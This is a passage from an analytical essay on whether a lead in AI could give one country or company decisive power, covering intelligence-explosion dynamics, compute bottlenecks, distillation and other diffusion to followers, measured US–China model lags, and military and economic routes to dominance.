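A large ratio does not require r to be above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that automation could make research ten times faster and the acceleration could then stop, yet developers would still make a decade of progress at the old pace every year. A rival four months behind would then be behind by forty months of progress at the old pace. The value of r affects how far and how fast the gap could grow, but even a feedback loop that doesn't keep accelerating could produce a gap of several years' worth of progress.

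### What a lasting lead needs

A lead that opens in this way lasts only if returns to research stay high, and Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to expect growth spurts that stall. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by half, and further work on that process gains nothing. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

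They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. A self-improvement loop could produce systems that are very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, but not much better at the judgement needed in business or war. The leader's advantage would then be largest in AI research and much smaller in the abilities it would need to dominate others. However, a narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn new skills much more efficiently, which would turn the narrow lead into a broad one.

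Self-improvement gives a project a compounding advantage over its rivals only if it is also faster than other ways of advancing. If buying better chips or drawing on outside research works better, its rivals can do the same. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes this point about the claim that self-improving AI would lead to a single dominant agent.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. They think an explosion that also relied on AI to improve and build chips would spread power more widely, because it would involve many industries and countries.

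The leader also has to keep its results to itself. If it sells access to its best system, competitors can use that system for their own research, so it may have to give up revenue to protect its lead. Theft is another danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals, but note that other analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

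Finally, the leader cannot pause for long without losing much of its advantage. If followers carry on, each month it pauses shortens its lead by a month. With capability doubling every month, a leader four months ahead that paused for two months of safety checks would go from 16 times its followers' capability to 4 times. This is awkward for a strategy meant to let a careful actor win. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead partly so that the leader has time to pause, but the faster the intelligence explosion, the more of its advantage the leader loses with each month of caution.

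### The dispute over computing power

The most contested condition is that the leader must not run short of chips for experiments. AI researchers need to train trial models to work out most improvements, and automating the researchers does not increase the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research compute for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

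The result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company has a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips. If research effort grows with the square root of each, it rises tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already fully used, research effort doesn't rise at all, and the extra researchers can at best choose more carefully which tests to run.

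Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by looking at how the relative prices of labour and compute affected AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive. They suggest companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

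Eth and Davidson expect limited compute to slow the loop, but not necessarily to stop it. Algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could perform more of them in each round. This works if small experiments remain informative. If the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the model the company wants to build, and that model keeps growing, the savings disappear. Nobody outside the companies knows how the need for experiments changes with the size of the final model.

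Another difficulty is that algorithmic progress seems to have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate the gain in the first stage of training at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Some better algorithms may therefore help only with more computing power. In an extreme model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until the developer gets more chips, so a software-only explosion stops.

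The past bias towards large scale may also have arisen simply because companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed supply. Automated researchers who were short of chips might look for such algorithms and find them.

### How quickly the loop can turn

The time each round takes may limit the loop even when chips are plentiful. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that most mathematical models ignore this time because they treat improvement as continuous, with a growth rate that depends on current capability. In the standard equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, capability A grows exponentially if the exponent r is 1 and reaches infinity at a definite date if r is higher. (Ord's r is a different quantity from Forethought's, although both have a threshold at 1.) He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity,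 but the equation has no case between exponential growth and reaching infinity at a definite date.

Real improvements arrive in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If every cycle takes at least a week, capability cannot become infinite by any definite date, however large each gain is.

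He illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles every three months. This is still extremely rapid growth, but a follower has time to react.

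Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and redesigning the first stage of training takes months. An AI system can change the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this alone to run out quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model, in which the loop's behaviour depends on how much of each gain feeds back into research, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long the feedback takes.

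On the path Ord finds plausible, AI capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human researchers, then accelerates, then grows exponentially at a faster rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally plateaus. If a follower stayed a constant time behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise during the acceleration, stay high during the faster exponential growth, and fall back at the plateau. The leader's greatest advantage could last for years or weeks, depending on how far the plateau is above the starting point.

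Ord adds that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether an intelligence explosion will continue to completion, because strong growth at one stage can make up for weak growth at another. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times.

### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless consider it one of the most important tasks in the field to measure whether the loop already sustains itself. Two of them explain in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration in AI capabilities. (METR is a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI.) They ask when progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition has three factors:

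return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The first factor, r, is set at 1, and the third is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on Epoch AI's index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

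There is hardly any direct evidence on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from engineers' reports. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and a July 2025 METR study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report published in April 2026. A fourfold gain spread over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

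The result depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If the real productivity gain was only twofold, the top of the range technical workers reported in a METR survey, the measured figure falls to about 4%. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. Their finding is reasonable evidence that AI research had not yet taken off by itself in mid-2026, but weak evidence about the following year.

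Other indicators have risen quickly, and most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day grew roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared Claude with human researchers in choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

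These figures measure activity more than progress. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a company may spend more on AI assistance before it knows how much that helps. Test results also vary with the kind of work. According to the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, the newest models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

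In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the METR study, since a system might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

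### Can a lead in chips become a lead in algorithms?

In *2028*, Anthropic applies this argument to the contest with China. It argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", producing a durable lead in AI. It reasons that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this cycle will speed up as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which the United States has about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions.

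The first part of the claim is plausible, given how much compute goes into experiments. But an advantage can be large without compounding. Suppose a developer has eleven times as many chips as its rival and does eleven times as much research, and that r is 1. Its algorithms will be eleven times as efficient, which together with the extra chips gives it 121 times the effective compute. That ratio stays the same as long as people do the research and both sides expand at the same rate. Once AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, the ratio levels off if r is below 1 and keeps growing if r is 1 or more. Saying that the advantage compounds therefore assumes that r is at least 1, which the estimates leave open.

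The two halves of the argument are also in tension. The more AI research depends on experiments, the more valuable a lead in chips becomes, but the harder it is for software to improve itself without more chips. If automated researchers need only a few experiments, an intelligence explosion is more likely, but a rival with far fewer chips could start one too, though later and more slowly.

The bias of algorithmic progress towards large scale also helps Anthropic's case. In the extreme model above, a leader with 100 units of compute and algorithms of quality 100 has a capability of 10,000. A follower that steals the same algorithms but has only 10 units of compute reaches 100. Ten times the chips produce a hundredfold advantage, even though both sides know the same algorithms. In such a world, export controls on chips would protect a lead better than guarding research would. But if the bias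 only reflects what rich companies chose to look for, export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well with less compute.

The simple arithmetic fits the record so far poorly. On Epoch AI's index, a 121-fold advantage would be worth about 31 points, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At the recent pace, gaining 31 points would take over two years, but Anthropic estimates the actual American lead at several months or more. The elevenfold figure assumes a future with tighter controls, which explains part of the difference. Anthropic, which has campaigned for those controls and competes with the Chinese companies, attributes the rest to the talent of Chinese researchers, chips obtained through loopholes, and distillation. If it is right about distillation, American compute has also been improving Chinese models.

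## How fast capability spreads to followers

Critics think the argument underrates diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others through distillation and other means. A leader wins only if self-improvement widens its lead faster than diffusion narrows it.

### How followers catch up

Followers can discover the leaders' methods for themselves. A rival's success makes this easier even if the rival publishes nothing, because it shows that an approach works. Within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies had reasoning models, some of which took several times less compute to train. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which is about whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. He thinks a shortage of chips pushes followers to try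 risky methods that save compute, while a company about to start an enormous training run tends to use methods it already knows. But discovery also takes experiments, which require chips. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, produced many of the field's biggest advances, so Ho doubts that followers will out-invent them.

Reading about a discovery takes less work than making one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately has to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so being able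 to copy has not replaced their own research. The leader can also read its followers' papers. If it learns as much from them as they learn from its own, publication does not reduce the advantage of having ten times the compute.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, but better pay draws others in the opposite direction. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay in China to work.

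Distillation favours followers more than the other legal channels do, because the leader has no better model to learn from. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to send to the stronger model. Companies legitimately distil their own models, but some distil competitors' models without permission. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee about a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

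How much distillation helps followers is uncertain. DeepSeek's R1 scored 72% on a difficult science test. A model distilled from it with nearly as many active parameters scored 62%, but one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored only 34%. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though less than tenfold. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for the quality of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the architecture.

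Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering, and they try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that these defences will be enough, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Customers who use Claude to write software can also still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a follower can train a model on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

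Anyone who stole a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, would get the whole capability at once. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size Z.ai planned for its next flagship, takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a desktop hard drive. Developers can make theft harder by limiting who can reach the file and how fast data can leave the building. A thief also needs enough chips to run the model, and the stolen copy will go out of date unless the thief can improve it.

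Open-weight models spread capability without theft, because the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that many companies can then sell access to the model, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. This spread depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and Ho notes that Alibaba and Meta have both shown signs of publishing less.

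Commercial access lets customers use a capability but doesn't give them the means to produce it. They can use the best model on the day of its release, but lose it if the supplier or a government cuts off access. Rival developers can also use a leader's models in their own research, as Anthropic complains that Chinese companies do. To prevent this, the leader has to give up some sales.

ChinaTalk compares these advantages to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. Waiting also makes some inputs cheaper, since the datasets and training exercises that leaders buy often sell for far less months later. The article puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without American work to follow. Most of that difference comes from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American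 companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation seems to cancel half of it. If so, followers would slow down somewhat whenever the leader did, and the article concludes that the United States could slow its own developers without giving up its whole lead.

None of this means followers are ahead, and Ho thinks companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier. But the argument fails if followers stay close enough to undo the leader's advantage, even if they never overtake it.

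### Measured lags

Several organisations have tried to measure how far followers trail. Epoch AI uses its capability index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work, and Digital Watch reports one of its results in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Anthropic gives a looser estimate in *2028*.

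| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many skills | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Top American and top Chinese models | At least several months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | American and Chinese models, many skills | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
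| Digital Watch on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |

To get its four-month figure, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked for the most recent date on which the top model of any kind was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of calculations on randomly resampled results. If the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore near the bottom of the range these data support.

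Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and leading companies do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and finds that the gap on public tests is little more than half the gap on private ones. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open-weight models badly.

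UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on that test, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and UK AISI draws no conclusions about skills other than hacking. It also declines to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

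*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between backward and forward lags. The backward lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are nearly always backward lags, because the forward lag is a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did.

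Hacking ability after the April jump shows how the two can differ. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the same network attack, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target; the best models did so on 20. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match Mythos "within months", so the forward lag for Mythos is at least seven months.

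Yet Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the same Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The lag also varied by field for GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged level overall with an American model about six months older, but level in hacking with one only four months older. A single number for the lag doesn't show these differences, which matter to the argument because a leader far ahead in one field may not be ahead in another that its rivals can use against it.

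Anthropic's estimate of "at least several months" is the vaguest. It sets no upper limit, and the company says such estimates are necessarily uncertain. It covers only model quality, not how well each country uses the models.

Still, the leading follower is not years behind in any of these estimates. A leader that stopped improving would probably lose its lead within about a year. But the lag has not shrunk steadily, and the figures give no reason to expect it to reach zero.

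### Adoption across an economy or an army

Economists and military historians also use "diffusion" to mean the adoption of a technology across an economy or an army. This adoption can be slow even in the country that builds the best AI.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the rise and fall of states depends largely on how widely they adopt general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. He argues that because these technologies raise productivity in many industries, the country that spreads them most widely gains most, whoever invented them. In his view, this matters more than inventing and then dominating a new industry, which is a common explanation of how countries rise. A few brilliant laboratories can't spread a technology this widely without large numbers of ordinary engineers.

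One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, the major science-based industry of the time, and its firms dominated the world market for synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economic power. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles and later cars. The gains built up over decades, as American colleges trained many mechanical engineers and common standards helped methods pass from one industry to the next.

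If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model matters very little. But Ding's theory explains how one country pulls ahead of the others, so it doesn't show that power stays spread out. Power could still concentrate in the country that puts AI to use most widely. The theory also concerns long-run economic strength, and a leader that used AI to build a decisive weapon would not have to wait for the rest of its economy to change.

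Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing better methods from developing products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Better models may arrive every few months, but a hospital or an army has to test them and retrain its people, and it will move more slowly where errors could do more harm. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar speed. They also warn that user numbers exaggerate adoption. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

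AI use had spread quickly by 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, published in April, in which half of employed AI users used it for work. The share of all workers is lower, since some do not use AI at all. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Anthropic's fourteenfold revenue growth shows that customers are also paying for much more AI than a year earlier.

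Within weeks, AI has changed what some organisations can achieve. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The task was close to ideal for AI because the work was entirely digital and programmers could check the results. This is evidence against a forecast of slow change everywhere, but it does not show how long a hospital or a car factory would take. Most of the adoption figures measure use or spending, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delay to come from reorganising work.

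American companies that use Chinese models lend some support to Ding's claim that countries can benefit from technology they did not invent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run such models on local servers. Polsia, a small San Francisco company, cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by using a MiniMax model for most of its needs, although its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. In a test the article describes, seven models each built an online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked fully, but they cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with an Alibaba model. The leader's technical advantage is worth little when the second-best model is good enough. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier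 models could be losing ground for this reason.

These examples do not show that China is adopting AI faster than the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, though revenue understates the use of models that anyone can download for free.

There is less evidence about armies. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability in hacking, autonomous targeting or drone swarms in weeks, and reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Weeks may be realistic for hacking, which the model does mostly by itself, but targeting also needs weapons, communications, and commanders who trust the system.

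### What defenders answer

Supporters of the argument reply that knowing how to build a model is no use without chips. Anthropic cites figures that put Huawei's output of computing power at no more than 4% of Nvidia's. The full gap is wider, because those figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese manufacturers cannot get the most advanced machines for printing circuits or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The gap between individual chips is also large. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Huawei's upcoming processor at 2 petaflops, a measure of calculating speed, and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50, depending on the task.

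Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In November 2026 the US government restricted renting. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s, a very small cluster by frontier standards. It estimates that rented machines provide a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Z.ai had already missed its target for its next flagship, partly because of defences against distillation.

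The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, and on how well Chinese chips perform. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said 2027 would be critical in showing whether systems built with those chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if followers had no American work to follow, which is near the lower end of that range. But a lead that has to be locked in is not automatic. It depends on export licences, inspectors and a continuing effort to catch resellers, and governments can choose not to pursue these. Defenders of the argument can answer that the United States and its allies can restrict chips on their own, while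 a treaty to slow AI needs China's consent. That is a reason to think controls are easier than a treaty, but it does not show that power would concentrate whatever anyone did.

Defenders also point out that the best models are no longer on general sale. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and both Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. Most estimates of the lag compare release dates, so they leave out this delay. If the leader holds a model for four months before release and the follower holds its own for two, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of nine. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

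Withholding a model also gives followers less to distil. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, if following closely saves Chinese companies six months and American companies withhold their models for six months longer, their relative positions may hardly change. A leader could then spend longer on safety tests without losing much of its lead, though it would give up sales and still have to guard the model against theft.

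Finally, even a short lag might be enough to concentrate power in an intelligence explosion. If capability doubled every month, a four-month lag would mean a sixteenfold gap, and most of the channels through which capability spreads would be too slow to help followers catch up. The leader's capability would grow eightfold during a follower's three-month training run. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, which the leader would have good reason not to sell. Theft would still be fast, but a thief with few chips could run only a few copies.

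The lags measured up to 2026 do not rule this out, because they come from years in which people directed most of the research and companies sold much of what they built. Ho also expects frontier companies' use of their own models in research to matter much more within a few years, and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed. But the leader would begin the explosion with rivals only months behind, each with its own staff, chips and recent models. To win, it would have to use its temporary superiority to gain control over them before they reached the same stage.

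## From an AI lead to control over rivals

Supporters of the conversion premise think better AI could lead to control over other states in three ways. The leader could become so strong militarily that its rivals could not resist it even together. Its economy could outgrow everyone else's. Or it could use persuasion or manipulation to gain political influence over other countries until their governments stopped opposing it.

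This step is easy to take for granted. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a plan in which the US government builds superintelligence first. They count turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the plan's difficult challenges, and they list how to do it as an open research question. (Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they are not neutral about such plans.)

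### Military superiority

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose a race to superintelligence but set out the conditions for its winner to gain a decisive military advantage. The winner's military capability would have to increase very suddenly. If AI improved weapons gradually, other states could keep roughly level through their own programmes, and could intervene if they saw early where the leader was heading. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its demands.

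A sudden leap in AI does not guarantee a sudden leap in weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with the research organisation RAND. Even if AI produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm, factories have to build the drones and an army has to work out how to use them, which takes thousands of small decisions. A follower four months behind in AI might have a similar design before the leader had built many drones. Cyberweapons are the most likely source of a sudden leap because they need almost no manufacturing.

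The harder condition is defeating nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggests that powerful AI could find and strike the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, run influence operations against the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that AI might locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

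Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. To escape retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and the rival could make this harder with decoys. Nobody could rehearse the strike, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

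A rough calculation shows how hard it is to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the chance of destroying each weapon is 99.9%, the probability rises to about 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives.

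Even a perfect missile defence could be bypassed, because a nuclear weapon does not have to arrive by missile. A state that feared such a defence could hide small nuclear devices in the leading state's territory or send them into its ports by underwater drone. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. He also expects states to protect their nuclear command systems by isolating them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. If a cyberattack did disrupt communications, the effect would wear off, so the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before then.

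The calculation above overstates the defender's security in two respects. First, an attacker can combine a strike with a shield. If three weapons survive the strike and the shield has a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance that none gets through is 73%. Second, failures may be linked, since one flaw in the software that controls every launcher could disable them all, however many there are. Countermeasures also take time, and a very fast intelligence explosion might leave a rival only months to build them. But a worried state can start isolating its command systems and buying decoys years before any such explosion.

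Amodei accepts that deterrence may hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Fearon objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He argues that if AI might do anything, no policy offers protection, and racing for such powers makes little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

Fearon argues persuasively that a state leading in AI could not be confident of escaping retaliation. He says less about a leader willing to gamble, or about a rival so unsure of its own deterrent that it gives in. For these cases, he compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. He argues that a government fighting for its survival will usually bid more than one that wants to extend its power.

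Most states have no nuclear weapons, so a smaller lead might be enough to subdue them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue many adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They contrast it with a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival at the leader's mercy. Fearon agrees that AI could help its first users take territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AI would help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Winning battles also may not bring lasting control. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

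### Economic outgrowth

The economic route needs no war. Suppose one country produces 25% of the world's output, about the American share, and starts growing much faster than the rest. The ratio of its output to everyone else's begins at 1:3. To produce 99% of the total it has to reach 99:1, a 297-fold increase. If the country grows at a rate g and the rest at 3% a year, the time this takes is:

years = ln 297 ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.03)

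| Annual growth of the leader | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 22 | 37 |
| 30% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 9 |

These growth rates are extraordinarily high. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might allow sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year. At 10%, the country would need 87 years to reach 99%.

The result also depends on the rest of the world continuing to grow at 3%. If other countries instead adopt the same technology after three years and then grow as fast as the leader, the leader's share stops rising at 40% with 30% growth, or at 71% with 100% growth. The leader's economy would be very large in either case, but the rest of the world would still have a large economy.

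Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a different growth path, in which growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which increases output and lets it build more still. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect such an acceleration. But if it happened and countries did not trade, the biggest economy would grow fastest and its share of world output would keep rising.

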